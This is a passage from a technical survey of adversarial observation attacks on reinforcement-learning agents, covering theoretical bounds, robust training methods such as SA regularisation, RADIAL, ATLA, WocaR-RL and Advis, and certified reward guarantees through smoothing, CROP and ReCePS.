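The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy, π′(a | s) = π(a | ν(s)), and applies a limit from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) on how much the returns of two policies can differ. To see more simply where the terms come from, we can run the attacked and unattacked agents side by side, using the same random numbers. While they are in the same state, we can arrange the draws so that they choose different actions with probability at most D.

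At step t, the attacked agent's action differs from the unattacked agent's with probability at most D. The probability that at least one of the t earlier actions differed and led the attacked agent to a different state is at most tD. In either case, it loses at most 2R at that step, by getting −R instead of R. Discounting these losses and adding them up over all steps gives 2RD/(1 − γ) for wrong actions at the current step and 2γRD/(1 − γ)² for the effects of earlier ones. At γ = 0.99, these are 200RD and 19,800RD, so almost the whole bound comes from wrong actions that lead to bad states later.

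The two terms add up to 20,000RD. The published constant is 19,802 because Zhang and colleagues do not divide the term for present actions by 1 − γ. The 1% difference hardly matters in practice.

The size of the constant matters more. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200. The bound exceeds 200 when D exceeds about 0.01, so it is informative only if no permitted report shifts the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point. For a deterministic policy, D is either 0 or 1, so the bound either shows that the agent loses nothing or is uninformative. In the three-state world, the policy that is best without an adversary loses 100, while the bound is 19,802.

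In some environments, however, the loss comes close to the bound. Suppose a robot on a ledge earns 1 for each correct step, and a wrong step drops it to a place where it gets −1 from then on. If false reports raise the chance of a wrong step from 0 to 0.001, the robot loses 18.2, close to the corrected bound of 20. If a wrong step affects only the reward for that step, the loss is 0.2, a hundredth of the bound. A formula that uses only γ, R and D gives the same bound in both cases, so the bound has to be large enough to cover the ledge.

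A policy can also have a small D and still perform poorly. The coin-toss policy has a D of 0 and loses nothing to the adversary, but its value is only 50 even without one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless use the bound to justify penalising large shifts during training, alongside the agent's ordinary objective.

### When false reports leave the best action unchanged

The three-state world may be unusual. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study SA-MDPs in which every state the adversary may report has the same best action as the true state. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is then also optimal under attack, from every state and without randomness or memory. An agent that follows this policy exactly takes the right action whichever permitted report it gets, so being robust does not reduce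 its ordinary performance.

The three-state world breaks this condition, because the adversary can report S1, where the agent should move, as S2, where it should stay. Changing each pixel in a Pong frame by a thousandth doesn't move the ball, so the best move is normally the same for the altered frame as for the original. Li and colleagues argue that the exceptions make up almost none of the state space in complex tasks. If so, the failures of Atari agents under tiny perturbations come mainly from networks that approximate a good policy badly, and a robust policy exists for them to learn.

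The argument is less convincing for larger errors. A position error of two metres can easily put a car on the wrong side of a junction. A small share of states can also account for much of the harm, since an attacker can try to steer the agent into those states and may need only one false report at the right moment.

### Agents and adversaries with memory

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. This assumption doesn't weaken the adversary against a fixed policy without memory, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP, which always has an optimal solution of that kind. It does limit the adversary when the agent remembers earlier observations, because an adversary with memory can mislead the agent early to exploit its mistaken beliefs later.

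Memory can help a lot against an adversary that doesn't adapt. In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues kept the adversary fixed in the grid with the traps and used a POMDP solver to find a policy with eight internal memory states. This policy earned an almost perfect reward, but the adversary could not respond to it. Memory alone is also not enough. When the same researchers trained simulated robots in the ordinary way with an LSTM (a network that carries information from step to step), the strongest attack still cut the return from 3,060 to 784 on Hopper and from 5,609 to −886 on HalfCheetah. The return under attack was slightly better than without memory on Hopper, but worse on HalfCheetah.

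Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, use memory more explicitly. Their agent keeps a list of the true states that are consistent with its past observations and actions. Suppose an attacker can shift a robot's position reading by at most one cell in a corridor. A reading of 5 means the robot is in cell 4, 5 or 6. It moves one cell to the right, so it is now in cell 5, 6 or 7. If it reads 5 again, only cells 5 and 6 fit both readings. If it then moves right again and reads 8, it must be in cell 7.

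When several states remain possible, the agent takes the action whose lowest Q-value across those states is highest. An agent in a POMDP would give each state a probability, but that requires knowing how often the sensor makes each error, and here the attacker decides that. Sun and Zheng leave open how well a strong attacker could exploit or manipulate the list of possible states. In the three-state world, the list never gets shorter because every report fits every state.

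Even there, memory helps an agent that knows its starting state. From S1, it can move once and then stay, which earns the full 100 whatever the adversary reports, while no memoryless policy earns more than about 61. But the same plan earns 99 from S2, and it earns 0 from S3 because the single move takes the agent to S1, where it stays.

Zhang and colleagues had left open whether a policy that made better use of memory could be best from every state. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the same three states to prove that no policy is. A best policy would have to earn 100 from S3 and more than 0 from S1. To earn more than 0 from S1 when the adversary reports truthfully, the agent must at some point have a chance of moving after seeing only reports of S1. But an adversary can produce the same reports when the agent starts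 in S3. The agent then stays in S3 until that point, when it may move and lose a reward, so it earns less than 100.

The proof relies on the agent not seeing its rewards as it acts. If it could see them, it could stay once and move only if it got 0, which would earn 99 from S1 and 100 from S2 and S3. Even then, no policy would be best from every state, but the agent would give up only one point.

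Kaplowitz and colleagues show that a best policy with memory does exist if the probabilities of the starting states are known. This policy maximises the agent's worst-case return averaged over those states. It is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. Giving both sides memory can help or hurt the agent. In a two-step game that the researchers solved by hand, the agent's value was 0.25 when neither side had memory and 0 when both did, because the adversary could adapt its second report to the agent's first action.

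They found the opposite in a short stretch of the Atari game Freeway, with 12 decisions of 30 frames each. The agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 with an adversary when neither side had memory, and 0.817 when both did. From the game's usual start, the agent could play a fixed series of moves without looking at the screen, so no false observation could hurt it. They therefore started the game at random from one of two positions, each of which the adversary could make look like the other.

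When Kaplowitz and colleagues computed such policies for randomly generated games, every two extra steps made the calculation take 20 to 30 times longer. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove that even approximating the best defence is NP-hard when an attacker can alter observations, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They also show how to compute a best defence efficiently for tasks of fixed length if the agent always sees the true state and the attacker can change only the agent's actions or the state itself.

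Finding the best attack is much easier. McMahan and colleagues show that if the victim has limited memory, the attacker can still treat it as part of an ordinary MDP by keeping track of what it remembers. This MDP grows with the number of histories that the victim's policy distinguishes, so memory makes the attacker's calculation longer.

In some environments, the agent can avoid the problem by staying where the attacker can't corrupt its observations. McMahan and colleagues tested a 10 × 10 grid with lava, where attacks were possible only in two corner regions. The best route without an attacker led through one of these regions, and false observations there reduced its return from 3 to −100. Their defence took a path between the two regions and still earned 3.

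## Training agents to withstand corrupted observations

The obvious way to protect an agent is to attack it during training, as researchers do with image classifiers. Behzadan and Munir tried this on Atari games in 2017. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, it raised the agent's score under attack from −21 to −5, according to Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues attacked half of the training frames in their own test. Their agent's score without an attack dropped from 21 to 10.1, and it still lost every point under attack.

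Simulated robots did even worse. Zhang and colleagues trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Hopper, a one-legged robot, had a return of 3,168 after ordinary training. After training with attacks on half of the steps, its return was 174 even without further attacks, and after training with attacks on every step it was 6.

### Why attacks disrupt learning

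Attacks during training can end an agent's attempts early, so it gets little practice at the later parts of a task. Suppose a walking robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step in ordinary training and a 5% chance under attack. It would get through the first 100 steps in 37% of ordinary attempts but only 0.6% of attempts under attack.

An agent also has to explore, which means trying different actions and comparing the returns. False observations make this comparison unreliable. If the agent observes "ledge on the left" when the ledge is sometimes on the right, stepping right sometimes works and sometimes ends in a fall, and the agent can't tell whether the action or the observation was wrong. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adds that a strong attack can make a task impossible even for an agent that has adapted to it, while an agent learns little from a weak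 one.

The choice of attack may have contributed too. When Zhang and colleagues trained robots with PPO, they used the observation that the agent's value network rated lowest. As they point out, that observation may not be one that makes the agent act badly. But the failure wasn't just the result of one bad set-up, because a similar form of adversarial training also did poorly in their later paper on learned adversaries. This version did not ruin ordinary performance, and Hopper's return without an attack was 2,755. The strongest attack cut that to 291, compared with 636 for a Hopper with no defence. Under attack, the two-legged Walker also did worse than with no defence. HalfCheetah and Ant did better than with no defence, but still lost more than 90% of their return.

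### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues instead proposed SA ("state-adversarial") regularisation, which trains the agent on true observations, without attacks. The training algorithm separately works out how much a false observation could have changed each action, and penalises large changes. The penalty is there because their bound on how much an attack can reduce the agent's reward depends on the size of these changes.

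A robot's policy outputs an average force μ(s) for each joint and adds random noise with covariance C. The penalty is

½ · sum over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ C⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

With one joint, each state adds half the squared change in force, divided by the variance of the noise, to the penalty. If a false observation can change the force from 0.5 to 0.8 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, that state adds ½ × 0.09/0.09 = 0.5. The trainer multiplies the total by a weight κ and adds it to the ordinary loss. For agents that choose the action with the highest Q-value, the penalty applies when a false observation could bring another action's Q-value close to or above that of the preferred action. As in virtual adversarial training, the trainer doesn't need to know the correct action.

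The inner maximum is hard to find because the penalty is at its minimum, zero, at the true observation. Its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction to search in. Zhang and colleagues either add random noise to the search or compute an upper limit on the penalty by carrying ranges of values through the network. For example, if x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2x₁ − 3x₂ lies between −1 and 0. Repeating this for every layer gives a range that contains every action an attacker could cause, and usually some that no attacker could cause.

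The results were much better than with attacks in the training data. For Humanoid, a two-legged robot whose observation has 376 numbers, the return under the strongest of five attacks rose from 884 with no defence to 6,074. In Pong, an agent trained to withstand changes of up to 1/255 per pixel won every point under PGD attacks of that size.

But the penalty is computed separately for each state and doesn't account for what a changed action leads to. When Zhang and colleagues later tested SA-trained robots against learned adversaries, Hopper's return fell from 3,705 to 1,076. A larger κ didn't solve the problem, and at the highest setting Hopper's return was only 1,436 even without an attack.

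### Bounding the training loss

Not every changed action matters, since two actions may be almost equally good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, a method that accounts for this. RADIAL uses the same kind of range calculation and trains on a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss.

For game-playing agents, the adversarial loss measures how far the ranges of different actions' Q-values overlap. Suppose the agent goes up, which has a Q-value of 2.0, and false observations can push this value as low as 1.7. Going down has a Q-value of 1.0, but false observations can push it up to 1.9. The ranges overlap by 0.2, so an attack might make the agent go down. RADIAL adds a safety margin of half the difference between the two Q-values, here 0.5, and multiplies the result by that difference:

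(1.9 − 1.7 + 0.5) × 1.0 = 0.7

Now suppose staying put has a Q-value of 1.95, which false observations can raise to 2.2. The ranges overlap more, but the mistake would hardly matter, so the loss is only (2.2 − 1.7 + 0.025) × 0.05, or about 0.03.

For agents that output continuous forces, RADIAL trains with an upper limit on the PPO loss. This limit uses the lowest probability that any permitted observation could give an action if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it turned out worse. Training then makes good actions likely and bad ones unlikely, even in the worst case.

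Oikarinen and colleagues trained Atari agents to withstand changes of up to 1/255 in their observations, then tested them with larger changes. At 5/255, the RADIAL agent still won every point in Pong, while the SA agent lost nearly all of them. In RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent scored 23,820 and the SA agent scored 3,350. The RADIAL agent took 17 hours to train, compared with 35 for the SA agent.

These tests used PGD, an attack designed to change the agent's action, whether or not the change lowers the score. In a few cases the new action happened to be better and the score rose. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, tested such agents on BankHeist at 3/255 with the learned adversary of Sun and colleagues, in which a "director" picks the action the victim should take. The SA and RADIAL agents both scored 1,176 under PGD but only 489 and 508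 under the learned adversary, still far above the 102 of an agent with no defence.

### Training against a learned adversary

If the most damaging attacks come from adversaries that plan ahead, the agent may need to train against one. ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from Zhang and colleagues' later paper, trains the agent and adversary networks in turn. It first updates the agent on episodes with false observations while keeping the adversary fixed, then updates the adversary to lower the agent's return while keeping the agent fixed. The adversary starts untrained, so it is probably weak while the agent learns the basics, which may be why ATLA avoids the collapse seen in the earlier attempts.

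Since a fixed adversary turns the agent's problem into a POMDP, Zhang and colleagues also gave some agents an LSTM as memory. They trained 21 agents for each set-up and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the return under the strongest attack they found.

| Robot | No defence | SA | ATLA | ATLA, memory | ATLA, memory and SA |
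|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

ATLA alone was less robust than SA regularisation on all four robots, and on Ant it hardly helped, probably because Ant's long observation gives the adversary too many possible changes to try. The combination in the last column was the most robust on every robot. Zhang and colleagues explain that SA regularisation addresses a weakness in the network, which reacts too strongly to small changes, while ATLA addresses a weakness in the policy, which takes risks that a false observation can turn into failures.

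Sun and colleagues used their stronger adversary in the same kind of alternating training, which later papers call PA-ATLA. But the adversary needs its own training in the environment, and the agent may adapt to that particular adversary. Liang and colleagues found that a Walker trained with PA-ATLA hopped on one leg. It earned a high return under attack, but they suspected the gait was an adaptation to one attacker.

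### Estimating the worst case from ordinary practice

Liang and colleagues' own method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust RL), estimates what an attacker could do without training one. It adds a second value network, which learns the return the agent would get from each action if an attacker did its worst from the next step onward:

Q̲(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q̲(s′, a′) ]

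A(s′) is the set of actions that an attacker could make the agent choose in the next state s′. The trainer computes this set with the range calculation described above. The network learns from steps the agent has already taken, so the agent doesn't need to take additional steps to train it.

The delivery robot in the corridor shows how this changes a decision. One step before the junction, continuing to it and then going straight ahead is worth 20 − 2 = 18. If an attacker changes the robot's choice at the junction, it ends up in the stairwell and gets −20 − 2 = −22. Suppose there is also a detour that takes five more steps but is safe from false observations, so it is worth 13 with or without an attack. An ordinary value network gives the junction a higher value than the detour, 18 to 13, while the worst-case network gives the detour the higher value, 13 to −22. WocaR-RL trains the policy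 on both values, and here any weight above 1/7 on the worst case makes the detour the better choice. SA regularisation could make the robot less likely to turn right at the junction, but it does not train the robot to avoid the junction.

WocaR-RL also includes the SA penalty, but weights each state by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values. Lin and colleagues used a similar gap to decide when to attack. On BankHeist, the WocaR-RL agent scored 754 against the learned adversary, about 50% more than the SA and RADIAL agents, and took 18 hours to train.

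Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, do without the second value network too. Their method, Advis, estimates the return under attack by giving ordinary episodes different weights. Suppose the robot goes straight at the junction in nine runs out of ten, for a return of 11, and turns into the stairwell in the other, for −29. Its average return is 7. If an attack could reduce the probability of going straight from 0.9 to 0.5, each of the nine good runs gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 and the bad run gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted average is

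(9 × 0.5/0.9 × 11 + 5 × (−29)) / 10 = −9

This is the return the robot would get under that attack, although nobody attacked it.

An episode's weight is the product of these ratios over all its decisions. A run with twenty correct choices of this kind would get a weight of about 0.000008, and each wrong choice in place of a correct one would make the weight nine times larger, so a few unusual runs can dominate the estimate. Andam and colleagues limit the problem by starting with small perturbations, applying the weights to short stretches of an episode, and using versions of the estimate that vary less. However, short stretches also limit how far ahead the estimate extends. The probabilities are also approximate because Advis, like RADIAL, assumes the lowest probability for good actions and the highest for bad ones, and there may be no single false observation that produces both.

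### Six methods under the same attacks

Andam and colleagues then compared six methods on three robots in MuJoCo, the physics simulator that most of this research uses. They gave every method the same network size and two million training steps, and tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. The table again shows the return without an attack and then under the strongest attack. The last column compares each method's training time on HalfCheetah with undefended PPO's.

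| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9× |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0× |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1× |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9× |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1× |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4× |

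Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, although its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah was much smaller than the variation between episodes. It was also the fastest to train. But on Hopper, its return without an attack was about a quarter lower than the SA agent's. On Walker, Advis did better than SA regularisation when results were averaged over the strongest 2% of attackers or fewer, but worse when they were averaged over larger shares. All results come from three training runs per method.

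WocaR-RL came last on every robot, although Liang and colleagues had reported that its worst-case return on Walker was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's. The new test used many more attackers, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Andam and colleagues also tested every method without SA regularisation, a weighted form of which is one of WocaR-RL's three parts. Its absence may not fully explain the poor result, because Liang and colleagues found that WocaR-RL beat the ATLA methods on Hopper even without this part. Leaving out SA regularisation also hurts ATLA, which had worked best when combined with it and a memory. The table therefore compares the separate ideas fairly well, but not the strongest defence built on each. Andam and colleagues also designed one of the six methods, so a comparison by other researchers would be more convincing.

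The PA-ATLA Walker's results support the worry that an agent may learn to beat only the kind of attacker it trained against. Its return stayed at or above 3,700 against both kinds of adversary trained by reinforcement learning to attack it, but fell to 1,624 under an attack that follows the gradient of a separately learned value network.

### Keeping the task solvable

None of these methods determines how strong the training attacks should be. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a narrow bridge. In an open field an agent can recover from badly distorted observations, but on the bridge even a modest distortion may make it fall. An attack of fixed strength is therefore too weak for the field or too strong for the bridge. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an agent trained under attacks that make crossing impossible can't learn to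 reach the goal.

The proposed solution is to limit the damage instead of the size of the perturbation. For each state and action, let Q₀ be the best return possible without an attack and Q₁ the best possible under the worst permitted attack. An attack is "α-reward-preserving" if an agent that has adapted to it can still earn at least

Q₁ + α(Q₀ − Q₁)

With Q₀ = 100, Q₁ = 20 and α = 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of 68 under attack. The attacker can therefore distort observations heavily in the field but only slightly on the bridge.

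These best returns are unknown in a large task, so the method trains a value network to estimate the return for any state and attack strength. At each step it checks 40 strengths, finds the largest that meets the condition, and draws a random strength that is usually below it. The estimates are for a slightly older copy of the agent, so "solvable" means solvable for that copy. As the agent improves, the attacks get stronger.

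The researchers tested the method on HalfCheetah, starting from an agent that could already run and training it for another 30 million steps. Agents trained with a constant attack strength did well at about that strength and poorly at others. Agents trained with strengths drawn at random from the whole range did well across a wider range of attacks. Agents trained with reward-preserving attacks at α = 0.6 did better than those trained with random strengths at every level tested, and also when there was no attack. The experiment covered only one robot, three training runs and gradient-based attacks. It also doesn't show whether the method would work when an agent has to learn a task from scratch under attack.

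### Side effects of robust training

Robust training often lowers performance when there is no attack. In Zhang and colleagues' later paper, SA regularisation cut the attack-free return on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 3,632. RADIAL cut it from 5,566 to 4,724, and under small perturbations the agent did better with no defence.

In other cases ordinary performance improved. SA regularisation raised Humanoid's return from 5,271 to 6,624. With DDPG, an older training algorithm, it raised Ant's from 1,487 to 2,254 and Walker's from 1,870 to 4,540. Zhang and colleagues point out that these robots have relatively large observations. But Ant's return fell from 5,687 to 4,292 with PPO, so observation size can't be the whole explanation. Ant gained with the algorithm that had given it the lower return under ordinary training. RADIAL's results fit this pattern, since Walker started from a lower return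 than HalfCheetah and gained. The penalty may therefore stabilise training that was going poorly, although none of these experiments was designed to test this.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested RADIAL on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, it reduced the score on the training levels from 8.31 to 7.12, but scores on new levels were almost the same (6.65 and 6.66), so the agent had apparently lost only what it had learned about particular levels. But in Jumper, the score on new levels also fell, from 4.22 to 3.85. Under attacks of size 5/255 on new levels, RADIAL roughly doubled the score in CoinRun and tripled it in Fruitbot.

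Training a robot under attack can be dangerous outside a simulator, because the robot may fall and break. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) leaves the policy unchanged and filters the observations it receives. One network learns what normal sequences of observations look like and flags those that don't fit, and a second then tries to reconstruct the true observation. Xiong and colleagues train the second network by attacking recorded observations, so the robot never has to act on false ones during training. Their robots did about as well under attack as those trained with ATLA, and performed as usual when there was no attack. However, the filter has to detect an attack before it can correct the observations, and Franzmeyer and colleagues showed that an attacker can make false observations very hard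 to detect.

Robust training may also replace old weaknesses with new ones. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained with SA regularisation. Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each agent's preferred action, and found such perturbations for the SA agents even within the limit of 1/255 they had trained for. The perturbations for SA agents consisted more of smooth changes across the image and less of fine, pixel-by-pixel patterns than those for ordinary agents. Korkmaz concludes that SA agents may be more sensitive to smooth changes. The result could also mean that training removed the weakness to fine patterns and left sensitivity to smooth changes as it was.

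A second test gives better evidence of new weaknesses. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much worse the agent's choice became, according to its own Q-values. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the ordinary agent was sensitive to pixels where the chicken crosses, while the SA agent was sensitive to a regular grid of pixels that had little to do with the game. In RoadRunner, the sensitive pixels moved from several rows to a single column, while in BankHeist the pattern stayed much the same. Setting a pixel to zero can change it by far more than 1/255, the limit used in SA training, so the training was not designed to protect against this. But a faulty camera could cause the same change, and a test that stays within the training limit would miss it.

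## Guaranteed lower bounds on an agent's reward

An agent that survives many attacks may still fail against a stronger one, as the Walker agent trained with PA-ATLA did. A robustness certificate is a proof that an agent's performance stays above some level under every attack within a stated limit, including untried ones.

The range calculations in SA regularisation and RADIAL can certify single actions. If no permitted observation raises another action's Q-value above that of the preferred one, an attacker can't change the agent's choice in that state. If this holds at every step, the attacker can't lower the total reward. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single unprotected step breaks the guarantee for the whole episode, even if the action at that step hardly matters. They certify the total reward directly.

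### From noisy images to noisy episodes

Their method extends randomised smoothing, which gives guarantees for classifiers without analysing the network. The user adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies thousands of noisy copies of the image, and takes the most common answer. Suppose a share p of the copies is classified as "cat". An attacker who moves the image by a distance B (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) also moves the cloud of noisy copies by B. If B is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share classified as "cat" can't fall much. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about how well any test can tell two distributions apart, gives the largest possible fall.

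An agent can add noise to each observation in the same way, but an attacker who watches the episode can respond to the noise. Suppose a car takes two position readings, and its steering after the first reveals whether the noise pushed that reading left or right. The attacker can then push the second reading in the same direction. This moves half of the cloud left and the other half right, so the cloud is no longer a shifted copy of the original, and the classifier's proof does not apply.

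Kumar and colleagues repair the proof for an attacker with a total budget B for the episode. If ε₁, ε₂ and so on are the changes to successive observations, then

√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B

The attacker may divide this budget freely and base each change on everything that has happened so far. An attacker who also acts at random gains nothing by it, because some fixed outcome of the random draws does at least as much harm as the average. The proof then works backwards from the end of the episode. In the worst case for the agent, the harm from the last two changes depends only on their combined length, so a single change of that length at the earlier step would do as much. Repeating this argument moves the whole budget to the first observation, when the attacker has seen no noise to respond to. What remains is a shifted Gaussian cloud, and the classifier's bound applies:

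P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here p is the success rate with noise but no attack, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome of the episode, such as winning a point. The proof doesn't require the Markov property or any knowledge of the policy, so it also applies to agents with memory.

Kumar and colleagues describe a one-step game that shows where the bound comes from. Suppose σ is 1, the true reading is 0, and the agent succeeds whenever the noisy reading is below 1.28, which happens 90% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 raises the reading by 0.5, so the agent now succeeds only if the noise is below 0.78, which happens 78% of the time. This success rate exactly equals the bound, so no formula that uses only p, B and σ can give a higher bound.

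The guarantee weakens quickly as the budget grows. The squares of the changes add up to B², so an attacker who spreads the budget evenly over 100 steps has a tenth of it for each step:

| Total budget | Budget per step over 100 steps | Guaranteed success rate, if p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.05σ | 0.78 |
| 1σ | 0.1σ | 0.61 |
| 2σ | 0.2σ | 0.24 |
| 3σ | 0.3σ | 0.04 |

More noise makes a given budget smaller relative to σ, but it also makes the agent worse at its task. With the budget in the first row, doubling the noise improves the guarantee only if p stays above about 0.85.

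### Guarantees in games

Kumar and colleagues bound the average reward by applying the formula to many reward thresholds. In CartPole, the agent gets 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced on a cart, up to 200. Suppose that with noise it lasts at least 100 steps in 90% of episodes and all 200 in 50%. Counting only these two thresholds, its average is at least 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5 = 140. Under an attack with a budget of 0.5σ, the formula guarantees rates of at least 78% and 31%, so the average is at least 109.

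The true rates are unknown, so Kumar and colleagues estimated them from 10,000 episodes and gave their guarantees with 95% confidence. They tested CartPole, Mountain Car (driving a weak car up a hill), 250 steps of Freeway, and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In CartPole and Pong, when the attack budget was large enough, the smoothed agents' guaranteed reward was higher than the reward undefended agents earned under an actual attack. Attacks on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the guarantees allowed for, which could mean that the guarantees were too low or that the attacks were weak.

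The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 points. Suppose each point is a separate contest that the agent wins 90% of the time. If an attacker adds a perturbation of size 0.5σ during every point, the agent still wins at least 78% of them. Over 21 points, the perturbations have a combined size of 0.5σ × √21, or about 2.3σ. The certificate must also hold in environments where an attacker could use all 2.3σ at the start and ruin every later point, so it guarantees a win rate of only 16%. In Pong, little carries over from one point to the next, but the formula doesn't account for that.

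### Certifying single actions with CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions as well as total reward. At each step, their agent computes Q-values for many noisy copies of the observation, averages them, and takes the action with the highest average. Averaging makes the Q-values change slowly as the observation changes, so an attacker has to move the observation some distance before another action comes out on top. If q₁ and q₂ are the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no change shorter than

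r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

can alter the action. For q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, r is 0.26σ. In Pong, r rose and fell in a regular rhythm over the game, which fits the earlier finding that some moments are much better for an attack than others.

In a deterministic environment, CROP can turn these distances into a bound on total reward. It searches through every action that a change of size ε could cause at each step, and the lowest return it finds is a guaranteed minimum for the episode. Policy smoothing guarantees only an average or a probability. The search can become very large, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps make about a million episodes. Wu and colleagues prune the search and reuse results for states already visited.

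A CROP bound that takes less computation adds noise to whole episodes, as policy smoothing does, and applies to percentiles of the return. An attacker who can change each of H observations by up to ε can change them by a total of ε√H. With ε = 0.05σ and 100 steps, the total is again 0.5σ, and the median return under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the return without an attack. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, object that CROP covers only attackers who don't adapt. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem leads to the same percentile formula for attackers who do adapt, so the objection affects CROP's proof more than the values of its bounds.

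Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and Highway, a driving simulation. RADIAL gave the strongest guarantees on Freeway, and SA regularisation with range calculations gave the strongest on Pong. On Freeway, noise levels up to 1.0 strengthened the guarantees for agents trained with either method. On Pong, only levels of about 0.01 to 0.03 suited most agents, and the search guaranteed a reward above zero only against small perturbations. Some agents did equally well under PGD attacks but had very different guarantees.

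### Better bounds and better agents

ReCePS, a method by Mu and colleagues, computes the bound by optimisation. Like Advis in the previous section, it reweights ordinary episodes, but it searches for the weights that give the lowest average return. A limit on how far an attack can shift the distribution of episodes restricts these weights. The search reduces to a convex problem with two unknowns, which standard software solves quickly.

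ReCePS gave higher guarantees than policy smoothing on CartPole and especially on Freeway, although the difference shrank as the noise increased. With unlimited episodes and thresholds, ReCePS could not have beaten policy smoothing, because some environment reaches the policy-smoothing bound at every threshold at once. The gain must therefore come from how the two methods handle a limited number of episodes or thresholds.

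ReCePS also covers attackers who change a limited number of the agent's actions, and attackers whose absolute changes to the observations add up to no more than a set budget. Policy smoothing already covers the second kind of attacker, because the square root of the sum of the squared changes is never larger than the sum of their absolute values. With a budget of 0.5σ, ReCePS limits the shift in probabilities to 0.20, which lowers a success rate of 0.90 to a guaranteed 0.70, while policy smoothing guarantees 0.78.

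An average can hide rare disasters, which matter in a safety guarantee. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · return)], with β below 0

With the cautious measure at β = −1, an even chance of 0 or 2 counts as 0.57, although its average is 1. The experiments used noise levels of 0.05 for Lunar Lander, 0.2 for CartPole, and 0.5 for a machine-maintenance problem. Agents trained on the cautious measure generally had higher guarantees than ordinary agents, even for average reward. In Lunar Lander, the guarantees rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

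The maintenance problem suggests why. The agent sees how worn a machine is and can repair it at a cost of 2 or let it fail at a cost of 5. A cautious agent repairs earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of a badly worn machine is less likely to stop the agent from repairing it. An overcautious agent wastes money repairing machines that are still in good condition.

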